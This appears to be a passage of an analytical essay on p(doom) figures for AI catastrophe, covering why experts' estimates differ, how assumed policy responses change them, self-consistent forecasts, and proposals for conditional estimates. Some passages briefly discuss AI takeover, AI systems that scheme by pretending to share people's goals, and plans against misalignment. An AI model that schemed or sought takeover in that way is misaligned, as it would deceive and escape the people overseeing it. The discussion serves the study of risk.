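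But people who answer the same question still disagree enormously. Those two groups had the same definition and deadline for the first question, and their medians were still more than a hundredfold apart. They argued for weeks and hardly changed their estimates. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring them closer together. One of the best they found was likely to close only about one of the twenty percentage points between them.

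The choice of people to ask can matter as much as the question. A team that surveyed AI risk researchers at about the same time as Bensinger got a median of 10%, compared with his 30%, although its question also covered the misuse of AI and so should have produced a higher number. In the comments on Bensinger's results, he and one of that survey's organisers tried to work out why. Of the people who named their employer, 19% in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 2% in the other. MIRI's staff put the risk from AI that doesn't do what people intended at 80% on average, while people from the other named organisations put it at 28%. The other survey was also multiple choice, with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have led respondents to think low answers were normal.

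People may also adjust their estimates to suit their audience. One commenter had noticed that he quoted lower probabilities to people he thought would be put off by high ones. Bensinger suspected that forecasters sound like sober scientists when they call a risk unlikely but worth worrying about, and like cranks when they call it likely. If so, published estimates will be lower on average than private ones, whatever baseline people use.

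The most obvious reason estimates differ is that experts hold different beliefs about the technology. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to explain why the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, thinks it is effectively zero. Field found that experts tend to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't, and that many were highly skilled at machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

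Evidence is mixed on whether people give higher probabilities because they have heard more of the arguments. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk that Soares, MIRI's president, gave at Harvard. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same probabilities as people who didn't. Afterwards, those who had known only a little raised theirs by an average of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. So hearing a persuasive speaker make the case changes some minds, but that doesn't mean unworried people haven't heard it.

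Expecting slower progress doesn't explain the superforecasters' lack of worry either. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028.

To measure the effect of a baseline, researchers would have to change it and keep everything else the same. Kestin and Soares changed the baseline, but their survey also differed from AI Impacts' in other ways. They took AI Impacts' question with no time limit and told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". They asked it before a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the median answer from the 89 people they could track was in the 40–60% range,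 about ten times AI Impacts' 5%. But these people had chosen to attend the talk, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had improved for more than two years since AI Impacts surveyed researchers. Kestin and Soares say that their added clause may have raised the answers, but they can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

Saeri and colleagues come much closer, because they asked the same people about both baselines. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, reading one another's reasons between rounds. Under business as usual, meaning no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If people took "pragmatic" measures, only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

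For example, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% under business as usual and more than 10% with the measures, so they thought the measures would cut this risk by little more than half at most. For careless racing between developers, their estimate fell from 16.6% to between 5% and 10%, a reduction by a factor of 1.7 to 3.3. The threshold for these catastrophes is far below extinction, since $100 billion of damage is enough to count. The measures were also only pragmatic, and a treaty that halted AI development might do far more. Still, these reductions are close to Ord's guess that society's response will halve the total risk.

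Assuming a strong response instead of business as usual lowers an estimate by a factor of two or three, or by a factor of four on A's numbers. That is small compared with the spread of opinion. The concerned group's 20% is about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Among the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48.

Most of the gap must come from how dangerous the two groups think AI is, or how soon they think it will become dangerous. The sceptics' greater confidence in society would explain the gap only if they were almost certain of an effective response. A sceptic who agreed that the risk was 20% under business as usual, and thought an effective response would remove it completely, would have to be at least 99.4% sure of getting that response to arrive at 0.12%, and few people have that much faith in governments.

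Baselines therefore can't explain why LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree. They matter much more among people who are already worried, whose figures often differ by only a factor of two to four. Hubinger's 10% and Turner's one in three differ by this much, and different assumptions about the response could explain the whole difference. In addition, one was talking about extinction and the other about a takeover.

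Survey averages are uncertain by a similar amount. Suppose the risk under business as usual is twice the risk under the policy response people expect. If half of AI Impacts' respondents estimated the first and half estimated the second, and both halves held the same beliefs on average, the reported mean of 14.4% would be the average of 19.2% and 9.6%. AI Impacts already assigns different versions of its question at random, so it could test for this by adding a sentence about the policy response to one version.

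## Whether to count the response an estimate is meant to provoke

Choosing a baseline is hardest for people who publish an estimate to change what everyone does. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave humankind no better than even odds of surviving the century, as the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy recounts in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*. The subtitle of Rees's book called it "A Scientist's Warning", so he presumably hoped readers would act. If he expected them to, he should have counted their response in his estimate. The odds he gave would then have been better, but they might have worried fewer readers.

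Anyone who states a p(doom) to get AI regulated has the same problem. If they factor in the regulation they hope for, their estimate falls, and a lower estimate may lead to less regulation.

Economists met this problem long before AI researchers did. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. His conclusion was too pessimistic, at least in principle.

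### A figure that stays correct

Suppose a forecaster is so influential that the risk of catastrophe depends on the figure p she publishes:

f(p) = 40% − 0.5p

If she publishes 0%, nobody does anything and the risk is 40%. Each percentage point she adds to her figure frightens people into removing half a point of risk.

| She publishes | The risk becomes |
|---|---|
| 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 25% |
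| 25% | 27.5% |
| 26.7% | 26.7% |

Only the last figure is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after people react to it. The published figure, p, must equal the resulting risk, so p = 40% − 0.5p. That gives 1.5p = 40%, and p is about 26.7%.

She could also reach the self-consistent figure by correcting herself repeatedly, because each error is half the size of the one before. That wouldn't work if the public reacted more strongly. If f(p) were 60% − 1.25p, the self-consistent figure would still be 26.7%, but a forecaster who started at 40% would correct herself to 10%, then to 47.5%, then to less than 1%, so she would have to work out the figure before publishing anything.

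A self-consistent figure always exists if f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the published figure never makes the risk jump. On a graph of f with the published figure along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side, both from 0 to 100%, the two are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, since the risk can't be less than 0%, and ends on or below it, since the risk can't be more than 100%. A continuous curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, by the intermediate value theorem applied to f(p) − p, and the published figure at that point is self-consistent.

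The curve may touch the diagonal more than once, in which case several different estimates would each be correct if published. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw their money if the figure alarms them. Under the paper's formula, the newspaper would be right if it published 10%, 60% or 90%, but a run would be much less likely at 10% than at 90%. Something similar could happen with AI if very high estimates convinced people that nothing could be done. A forecaster with several correct figures to choose from should presumably publish the lowest.

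### When every figure is wrong

Now suppose that people act only if the published figure is at least 25%, and that their action cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. A law that halted AI development whenever an official estimate reached 25% might work like this. Every figure the forecaster could publish is then wrong. Anything below 25% is too low, because nobody acts and the risk is 40%, and anything from 25% up is too high, because people act and the risk is 10%. On the graph, f jumps from above the diagonal to below it at 25% without touching it.

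A forecaster seldom knows exactly how much alarm it takes to make people act, and her uncertainty can restore a correct answer. Say she thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% to 40%. If she publishes 28%, there is a 40% chance that she has reached it, and her probability of catastrophe is

40% × 10% + 60% × 40% = 28%

Oesterheld and colleagues also average over whatever the forecaster doesn't know about how people will react. The 28% was her honest credence when she published it, but she will have to revise it to either 10% or 40% as soon as she sees whether people act. Averaging doesn't help with the law, because everybody knows where its threshold is.

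Two papers from 1954, both relying on continuity, proved that a public prediction can be correct even if people react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, which can draw voters toward the likely winner or the underdog. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes both papers as replies to the sociologist Robert Merton, whose 1948 work on self-fulfilling prophecies had started a debate about whether social scientists could make correct predictions in public.

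*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) stresses that they showed only that a correct prediction was possible, and cites a later objection by Richard Henshel that people's reactions are rarely continuous. That seems true of AI policy, since a bill either passes or fails. But the objection is weaker for a probability than for a price, because a forecaster who is unsure how the vote will go can treat the chance of passage as changing gradually with the published estimate.

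Palacio-Vera's own objection is harder to answer. A self-consistent figure may exist without anybody being able to find it, because a forecaster would have to know the whole of f, including how far people will believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Nobody has measured anything like f for p(doom), so the 26.7% shows little more than that the problem can have a solution.

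### The case for counting the response

The argument for counting the response is short:

1. An unconditional estimate is the forecaster's probability that the catastrophe will happen.
2. Whether it happens depends partly on what people do, and some of what they do will be a reaction to estimates like hers.
3. So if she leaves out reactions that she expects, the figure she publishes isn't her probability.

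Most forecasters don't need to know how people will react to their estimates, because hardly anyone will react. Suppose forecaster A puts the risk at 40% under business as usual and 10% with a strong response. If publishing her estimate changed the chance of a strong response by one percentage point, which would be an unusually large effect, her estimate would change by 0.3 points, too little to show up in a p(doom) as people normally state it.

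She has to count the response that would happen without her, to accidents, to other people's warnings and to the technology itself. That response accounts for the difference between her 40% and her 17.5%. The small effect her own figure might have is not a good reason to leave it out, and doing so would cause a large error.

Some forecasts do have influence. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of the UN climate panel, whose probabilities governments consider when setting emissions targets. A movement can also have influence that no member has alone. If everyone who worries about AI began publishing lower figures in the same month, politicians might well notice.

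### Complacency

The main argument against counting the response is that it makes the figure lower and less alarming, so people will do less to reduce the risk. The risk will then be higher than if the forecaster had left the response out.

Under the formula f, this is correct. Publishing 40% brings the risk down to 20%, while publishing the self-consistent 26.7% leaves it at 26.7%. The accurate estimate therefore leaves the risk 6.7 percentage points higher, which is an enormous difference if the catastrophe is human extinction. The blog post suggests that climate scientists face a milder version of this choice. They worry that predictions that allowed for society's efforts would calm the fears that motivate those efforts.

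Election forecasts can also change the outcome they predict. In one of the models in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), a forecast that a candidate is nearly certain to win leads the candidate's supporters to stay home. A candidate who has a 95% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast has only a 59% chance once somebody publishes the 95% figure. This is a toy model, and real voters may react less strongly to a forecast.

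But if 40% is a better estimate to announce than 26.7% because it frightens people more, 80% is better still, since f(80%) is zero. Announcing 80% would not eliminate the danger, because f describes people who trust the forecaster, and they would stop trusting her when they learned how she chose her numbers. She could therefore get the 6.7-point gain perhaps once, and people would be less likely to believe her the next time she had something alarming to report.

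Lower figures don't discourage everyone, either. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a jam are hermits, and depositors who join a bank run are trackers. If A publishes 17.5% and explains that she expects a strong response, a hermit will conclude that other people are handling the problem, while a tracker will want to join them. Complacency is a serious danger only if the people whose response matters are mostly hermits, and nobody knows whether they are in the case of AI.

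### The idle argument

The other argument against counting the response is that doing so assumes the effort the estimate is meant to provoke. A campaigner who says "the risk is only 17.5%, because I expect you all to help" seems to give her audience a reason not to help.

People who reason this way about AI are repeating the "idle argument," which ancient critics used against the Stoic belief that fate determines everything. They argued that if you are ill, you are already fated either to recover or not, whether or not you see a doctor, so there is no point in seeing one. According to Soto's *The idle argument and Chrysippus’ rebuttal*, the charge was that a Stoic who applied this reasoning to the whole of life might refuse to act at all.

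The Stoic Chrysippus replied that some outcomes are "co-fated" with the actions that bring them about. If you are fated to recover because a doctor treats you, you are also fated to see the doctor. Cicero, in *de Fato* (44 BC), illustrates the point with the wrestler Milo. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he would wrestle without an opponent.

Chrysippus contrasted these outcomes with "simple" ones, which happen whatever anyone does. Outcomes are easy to misclassify. Cicero's example of a simple one is that Socrates will die on a particular day, but O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, points out that this is a poor choice because the day depends on what Socrates does. The presence of an asteroid on course for Earth is simple in this sense, but an AI catastrophe and its absence both depend on what people do.

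The reply also applies to probabilities, so it applies to A even though she doesn't think the outcome is fated. Her 17.5% depends on people's work, just as the near-zero risk from Sharpe's asteroid depended on diverting it. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* makes the same point with an example from football. Bookmakers usually expected Liverpool to win, but Mohamed Salah, the team's leading scorer, didn't conclude that his goals were unnecessary.

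Salah's goals made a large difference to Liverpool's chances, though, and most people who read a p(doom) are more like one supporter in the crowd. Such a reader can understand that the 17.5% depends on a great deal of work, see that her own share would change it by a tiny fraction of a point, and leave the work to others. She is free-riding, which is different from the idle argument's mistake, and Chrysippus's reply doesn't address it. A figure of 40% wouldn't change her reasoning either, since her share would be just as small.

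### Forecasts as a means of persuasion

A forecaster who wants action could leave the response out of her estimate and say so, which would make it a warning. Schubert suspected that warnings move people less than forecasts do, because everyone knows that somebody will act and can easily dismiss a warning about what would happen if nobody did.

This gives forecasters a motive to present a business-as-usual figure as a forecast. If A announces "my p(doom) is 40%" without saying more, many people will assume she expects a 40% chance of catastrophe, when she actually thinks the chance is 17.5%. Even if 40% is her true answer to a question about the present course, she has misled people if she knew they would take it as a forecast and preferred that they did. The honesty objection requires her only to say which figure she is giving, not to publish the lower one.

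Even forecasters who care about nothing but their own accuracy can have a reason to exaggerate. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* starts from the idea that experts should not use predictions to manipulate the world, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that the usual ways of rewarding accuracy don't prevent it. The formula f illustrates how. Under a common rule, the Brier score, a forecaster's penalty is the squared gap between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If publishing p makes the risk f(p), her expected penalty is

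f(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − f(p)) × p² = 0.4 − 1.3p + 2p²

The expected penalty is smallest when p is 32.5%, not 26.7%. The risk would then be 23.75%, so the forecaster would overstate it by almost nine points and still expect a better score than if she had given the accurate forecast of 26.7%. She gains because frightening people makes the catastrophe less likely, and very unlikely events are easier to forecast. Nobody would be left to score a forecast after extinction, but AI forecasters also make scored predictions about smaller disasters.

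The philosopher Hans Jonas defended alarming predictions on other grounds in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He wrote mainly about environmental damage and new technology. He argued that a prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. He thought it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists because things had turned out well, and that "to have been wrong may be their merit."

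The word "may" matters because alarmists can also simply be mistaken, and Jonas's sentence gives no way to tell the two cases apart.

*Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains Jonas's reasoning. Jonas believed people know what they don't want sooner than they know what they want, so imagining disasters helps them discover what they value. He also thought the stakes were now so high, and predictions so poor, that people should give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss. This is a rule for making decisions, and someone can follow it without believing doom is likely. For example, a government could estimate the risk of catastrophe at 5% and still prepare as if it were the main possibility.

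Jonas went further in places. He wondered whether an ecological crisis might require a well-meaning tyranny, and whether its rulers might have to use what Plato called a "noble lie" to make people accept a harder life. Kerry Whiteside saw ecological authoritarianism in his reasoning. Marianna Gensabella Furnari called the noble lie a self-contradictory solution, because it forces on people a responsibility they should take up freely.

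Dinneen defends Jonas by reading the passages on tyranny and lying as prophecies of doom themselves. On this view, Jonas described the tyranny that would become necessary if people didn't change their habits, in order to get them to change in time. Jonas's hope that the grim truth might inspire people without any lie gives this reading some support. But if Dinneen is right, the passages show a problem with forecasts meant as warnings, because Jonas's critics couldn't tell whether he was recommending tyranny or warning against it.

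### Enlightened doomsaying

Dupuy builds on Jonas and takes the honesty problem more seriously. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (Dupuy, 2020), he concludes that on Jonas's account an effective prophet of doom has to be a false prophet, because the prophet announces a future while knowing that the announcement will prevent it.

Dupuy sees no paradox in an ordinary conditional warning. His example is Bison futé, the French traffic service, which tells drivers how bad the roads would be if they kept to their plans. Many drivers then leave at another time, so the roads are clearer, but nobody accuses the service of lying.

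Dupuy doesn't think conditional warnings are enough for catastrophes, because he believes the main obstacle to action is disbelief, not uncertainty. People can have every reason to know a disaster is coming and still not believe it. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he recalls an old German adage that Primo Levi used to explain why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination until the very end: "Things whose existence is not morally possible cannot exist." If a catastrophe is only one possible future, people will assume that a different one will happen.

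Dupuy therefore proposes that people think of the future as already fixed, and look back on the present from there. He calls this view of time "projected time" and the approach "enlightened doomsaying". But if the fixed future contains the catastrophe, and this frightens people into preventing it, the future didn't contain it after all. A future that certainly contains no catastrophe doesn't work either, because it would frighten nobody. His solution is a future in which people avoid the catastrophe "barring an accident", where the accident has a very small probability, ε. This remaining chance of disaster frightens people into keeping it small.

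Dupuy regards this as a new metaphysics of time, but ordinary arithmetic gives much the same result. Suppose people react so strongly to a published estimate p that the risk becomes 40% − 39p, or zero if that would be negative. Then 1% is the only estimate that is still correct after it is published. An estimate of 0% would be wrong, because everyone would relax and the risk would be 40%. So a small remaining risk can sustain the effort that keeps it small, and nobody has to believe that the future is fixed. Dupuy would probably reject this translation, since he says in his 2020 essay that the uncertainty he has in mind can't be expressed as a probability, but that makes his proposal hard to use for anyone who has to state a probability.

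Dupuy's best example is the Cold War, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war dozens of times. Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary, concluded that they had been lucky. Dupuy suggests that the near misses may have kept leaders frightened enough to be careful. Both could be true, but relying on regular near misses to keep people careful is dangerous, especially with a technology that might not allow any.

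Dupuy wrote the 2020 essay against one group of doomsayers, the "collapsologists", French writers who predict the end of industrial civilisation. One of them, Yves Cochet, called collapse certain by about 2030 and said people could hardly change its course. Dupuy thinks such claims make disaster more likely because they persuade people to give up trying to prevent it. He thinks confident optimism is also dangerous, because it persuades people not to start trying. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1949 that people who are certain of war help to bring it about, while people who are certain of peace grow careless and drift into war. Dupuy also rejects as absurd an idea that some readers had credited to him, that the best way to avoid a catastrophe is to regard it as certain.

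Gillouard (2020), in *L’éthique en temps de catastrophe*, asks whether Jonas, Dupuy and the collapsologists can move people to act, and argues that it matters whether a writer places the catastrophe in the future or regards it as already under way. Most p(doom) figures are about a future catastrophe, so people can still do something about it or put off acting.

### Publishing two figures

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* proposes that forecasters avoid the difficulty by publishing conditional figures. A would publish both her 40%, as a warning, and her 10%, to show what the effort could achieve. The CDC did this with Ebola in 2014, although reporters mostly repeated the higher number.

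This deals with most of the objections. A isn't misleading anyone or assuming the effort she is asking for. Her figures also stay correct when people react to them, because a change in how likely people are to respond doesn't change what would happen if they did. There may be small exceptions, since a strong response rushed after a frightening headline might be less competent than one planned calmly, and the 10% would then be too low.

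A reader who commented on the post agreed that people should publish more conditional figures, but didn't accept that unconditional ones were paradoxical. The reader argued, as Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon did, that if people's reaction varies continuously with the published forecast, there is always at least one forecast that will be correct after they react to it. The exceptions would be cases like a friend who is determined to prove your prediction of his half-marathon time wrong.

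The reader is right about the logic, and conditional figures don't remove the puzzle for anyone who wants to know how likely the catastrophe is. An unconditional estimate also requires the probability of a strong response, and publishing that probability can change it. Suppose the true chance of a strong response is 90% minus half of the chance A publishes. If she publishes 90%, people relax and the true chance falls to 45%. If she publishes 45%, it rises to 67.5%. Only 60% remains true once she publishes it, and it makes her unconditional estimate of catastrophe 22%. This is the same calculation she faced with f, applied to the chance of a strong response instead of the chance of catastrophe.

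But A doesn't have to publish that probability. A donor or a legislator can work from the 40% and the 10%. Anyone who needs a forecast, such as a pension fund deciding how to invest for 2050, can combine the two figures with their own guess about what governments will do. Nobody will react to the fund's guess if the fund keeps it private.

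## Estimates tied to a named policy

Forecaster A's pair of figures, 40% without a strong response and 10% with one, is close to what Eliezer Yudkowsky has asked people to give instead of a p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, discusses his objection to p(doom). He said in a thread on X that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates at parties for the arrival of human-level AI, and that just as they seemed to be listening, they started trading p(doom) instead.

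### Yudkowsky's objections

His main objection was that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of catastrophe if people take a particular action, such as signing a treaty.

He also objected that people with the same number can have very different pictures of what will happen, as A and B do with their 17.5%. A commenter on the post compared such people to two partygoers who each have a list of numbers in mind and tell each other the average. They start out aware that they know nothing about each other's lists, but when both say "seven", they conclude that they agree, even though the lists may have no numbers in common.

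Yudkowsky's other three objections concern the people who give the numbers. His own intuitions about doom are rough, and he thinks that forcing them into figures might distort his thinking. He also objects that most people lack even elementary training in calibration, the skill of giving probabilities that match how often things happen. Finally, he says people now use p(doom) to classify one another, like "some sort of weird astrological sign".

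Those three objections apply equally to conditional figures. Someone with no training in probability won't give a better estimate when asked to assume a treaty, and may give a worse one, since a world with a treaty is harder to picture. People could also come to treat conditional figures like star signs.

Another commenter had never seen Yudkowsky defend at length the claim that numbers make thinking harder, and thought he was overlooking an obvious benefit of numbers, that people can check them against one another. That benefit is larger with conditional figures. If A said 40% without a strong response, 10% with one, a 75% chance of getting one and 25% overall, she could see that she had made a mistake, because the first three figures imply 17.5% overall. She couldn't make this check if she had given only the 25%.

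### The minimum policy that would prevent extinction

Yudkowsky suggested that people instead ask each other, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" According to the post, "nothing" is an acceptable answer.

One commenter feared that human-level AI was within reach, that superintelligence would soon follow, and that nobody could ever control superintelligence reliably. If human-level AI required models far larger than today's, the commenter thought the minimum policy was a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a military treaty between the US and China. If someone could build human-level AI for less than $50 million, the commenter thought perhaps no policy would be enough.

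That is much more informative than "90%" would have been, because it shows that the commenter's hopes depend on how much dangerous AI costs to build, which other people can debate and, to some extent, measure.

The LessWrong user 1a3orn also disliked p(doom), but thought the new question had as many problems. 1a3orn asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant, since it could be a UN treaty, the policy of American regulators, or a plan magically transferred into the heads of the top 20 people at the top 20 laboratories. An answer is incomplete unless it specifies who acts, because a halt that might be sufficient if every government enforced it might be useless if only one did.

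1a3orn also asked why there should be a single policy. Several measures might together prevent extinction even if none would alone, and asking for one policy could push people toward dramatic proposals. Someone replied that "X and Y" is a policy if X and Y are, so a package is a valid answer. That seems logically right, but people casually asked for "a policy" will probably still name a single large measure.

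The word "necessary" causes more trouble than "policy". If a treaty would be enough, but so would a breakthrough in controlling AI that governments then made compulsory, neither is necessary. The question then has no answer unless "one or the other" counts as a policy. A commenter proposed asking for a minimal *sufficient* policy instead, which avoids this problem.

The hardest problem is deciding how low the risk has to be before a policy counts as preventing extinction, since no policy makes it zero. A commenter asked whether Yudkowsky wanted a policy that left a 50%, 10% or 1% risk. Another found this unhelpfully intellectual, because nobody who asks how to fix a door wants to hear the probability that replacing the hinge will work. A third replied that doors are much easier than the future, and gave the example of asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading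 France in the next 50 years.

Readers of the post suggested several thresholds for stopping. One was when preventing extinction from AI was no longer at or near the top of civilisation's priorities, and another was when the risk was about as low as the background risk of nuclear war. Someone remembered Yudkowsky saying that he would take any solution that brought the chance of doom down to 50%, but couldn't find the source.

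The threshold determines whether answers to the question distinguish A from B. A puts the risk at 40% under business as usual and B at 20%, but both put it at 10% with a strong response.

| Highest risk that counts as "prevented" | A's minimum policy | B's minimum policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Neither option is enough | Neither option is enough |
| 15% | A strong response | A strong response |
| 30% | A strong response | Nothing |
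| 50% | Nothing | Nothing |

A and B gave the same p(doom), and they also give the same answer unless the threshold is at least 20% and below 40%. So Yudkowsky's question must state a threshold before anyone can compare the answers. Asking A and B for their conditional probabilities would have revealed the difference straight away.

1a3orn thought the question might help people form coalitions but not understand each other's views, because the policy someone favours follows from beliefs about AI that the answer leaves out. The answer about the $50 million suggests otherwise, at least when people give their reasons. Another commenter once argued with someone about the value of free speech and got nowhere until they discussed specific rules for social media, on which they quickly agreed. That is only one conversation, and people who agree about a treaty may still disagree about its urgency.

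### Two numbers instead of one

The post itself makes a more modest proposal, which is to keep p(doom) but split it into the risk under present techniques and the risk all things considered, because how difficult the problem is and how competently humanity will handle it are separate questions. The post also recommends a range, such as "somewhere between X and Y%", for anyone who has no grounds for a precise figure.

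The proposal has the advantage that most people already have some idea of both numbers. But the gap between them doesn't measure the value of better policy. The first number is conditional on somebody building superintelligence soon, while the second also includes futures in which nobody builds it for 50 years, perhaps because it turns out to be difficult. A person could therefore answer 60% and 20% while expecting nothing from governments.

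One commenter worried that people would quote the number for present techniques as a forecast, and noted that the two are extremely different for some people but not for others. If a newspaper printed the risk under business as usual as a forecast, it would overstate A's real expectation by 22.5 percentage points and B's by only 2.5. Readers would then think A and B disagree widely about what is going to happen, when they expect the same thing.

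### In defence of the bottom line

A different commenter thought "What's your P(AI takeover)?" was a totally reasonable question, and that it would be crazy to discuss the risk of a takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. Anyone trying to prevent one should have a picture of the situation definite enough to produce a rough number. (Yudkowsky's reluctance seemed especially odd to this commenter, since he plainly has strong opinions about the answer.)

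Yet the same commenter rarely used this overall estimate at work. The numbers the commenter found valuable were mostly probabilities of a bad outcome given "some setting of the latent facts about misalignment" and some strategy for reducing the risk. Latent facts are facts nobody knows yet, such as whether advanced AI systems will scheme, meaning pretend to share people's goals while working toward their own. One such number might be the risk if AI systems scheme and a careful company has a three-year lead over its rivals.

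These positions are compatible, because an outsider can judge how worried to be from the final estimate, but anyone deciding what to do needs the numbers that went into it.

On a podcast from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Buck asked his colleague Ryan Greenblatt for his p(doom). Greenblatt began by saying that it would depend on how you operationalise it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of an AI takeover separately for five levels of effort:

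| Plan | Who makes the effort | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years for safety work, with AI improving slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | A lead of one to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is barely interested | A limited amount of computing power |
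| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt's estimates run from 7% for Plan A to 75% for Plan E, a factor of more than ten, compared with four for forecaster A. A single p(doom) from him would be some average of these, and a reader couldn't tell which plans he had given the most weight.

He concluded that people should mainly try to advance Plans C and D, although Plan A leaves the lowest risk. That choice depends on the risk under each plan, how likely the plan is, and how much anyone can change that likelihood. A plan that would cut the risk to 7% is a poor use of effort if no amount of effort will bring it about.

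### A survey about engineered epidemics

Greenblatt's figures are one person's estimates, but in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for estimates tied to named safeguards. They considered a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, a danger smaller than extinction and much easier to define. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the probabilities they gave, first without any special assumption and then under various assumptions about what AI could do.

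The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the safeguards in two parts. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

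| What the experts assumed | Median estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Going by these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The superforecasters gave similar answers to the questions about what AI could do.

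These conditions are far more definite than "a strong response", because anyone can look up whether a country requires screening. The experts also held AI's abilities fixed while they varied the safeguards, so their estimates of 1.25% and 0.4% apply to equally capable AI.

The 1.25% estimate is conditional on what AI can do but not on which safeguards are in place, so an expert who expected companies to adopt some of them anyway would already have included their effect. The risk with no safeguards would then be higher than 1.25%, and the safeguards would reduce it by more than the table suggests.

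The survey also shows why conditional estimates can stay useful longer than unconditional ones. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already matched them by April 2025. The 0.3% estimate rested partly on a mistake about how fast AI was improving, but correcting it didn't require a new survey, because the experts had already given an estimate for the case where AI passed the test.

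Biologists can also test some of the steps between a capable model and an epidemic. The organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do molecular biology in a real laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after forecasters saw the results and one another's forecasts. There is no equivalent trial for an AI treaty, because there is only one world and so no control group.

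### The 2026 equivalent for AI catastrophe

The closest equivalent for AI catastrophe is the survey in which Saeri and colleagues asked experts about both business as usual and "pragmatic" measures, which they described only as "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by organisations and governments. For four of the risks, the experts' average estimates were:

| Source of the catastrophe | Business as usual | Pragmatic measures |
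|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Careless racing between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI that pursues goals people didn't intend | about 17% | 9% |

The survey's threshold for a catastrophe is far below extinction, so these figures are not estimates of p(doom). Because the rows overlap, adding them would count some catastrophes twice.

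Saeri and colleagues named a policy but deliberately said little about what it would involve. They feared that a more specific description, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning even experts wouldn't know. They acknowledge the drawback that different experts may have imagined different packages of measures. One might have pictured better testing inside companies and another a licensing system with inspectors, so the experts' average of 12% isn't an estimate for either policy.

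The four estimates that fell most all started relatively high. The experts may have thought those risks were easier to reduce, or known that work on them was already under way. High estimates also have further to fall, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

### Given a treaty, or because of a treaty

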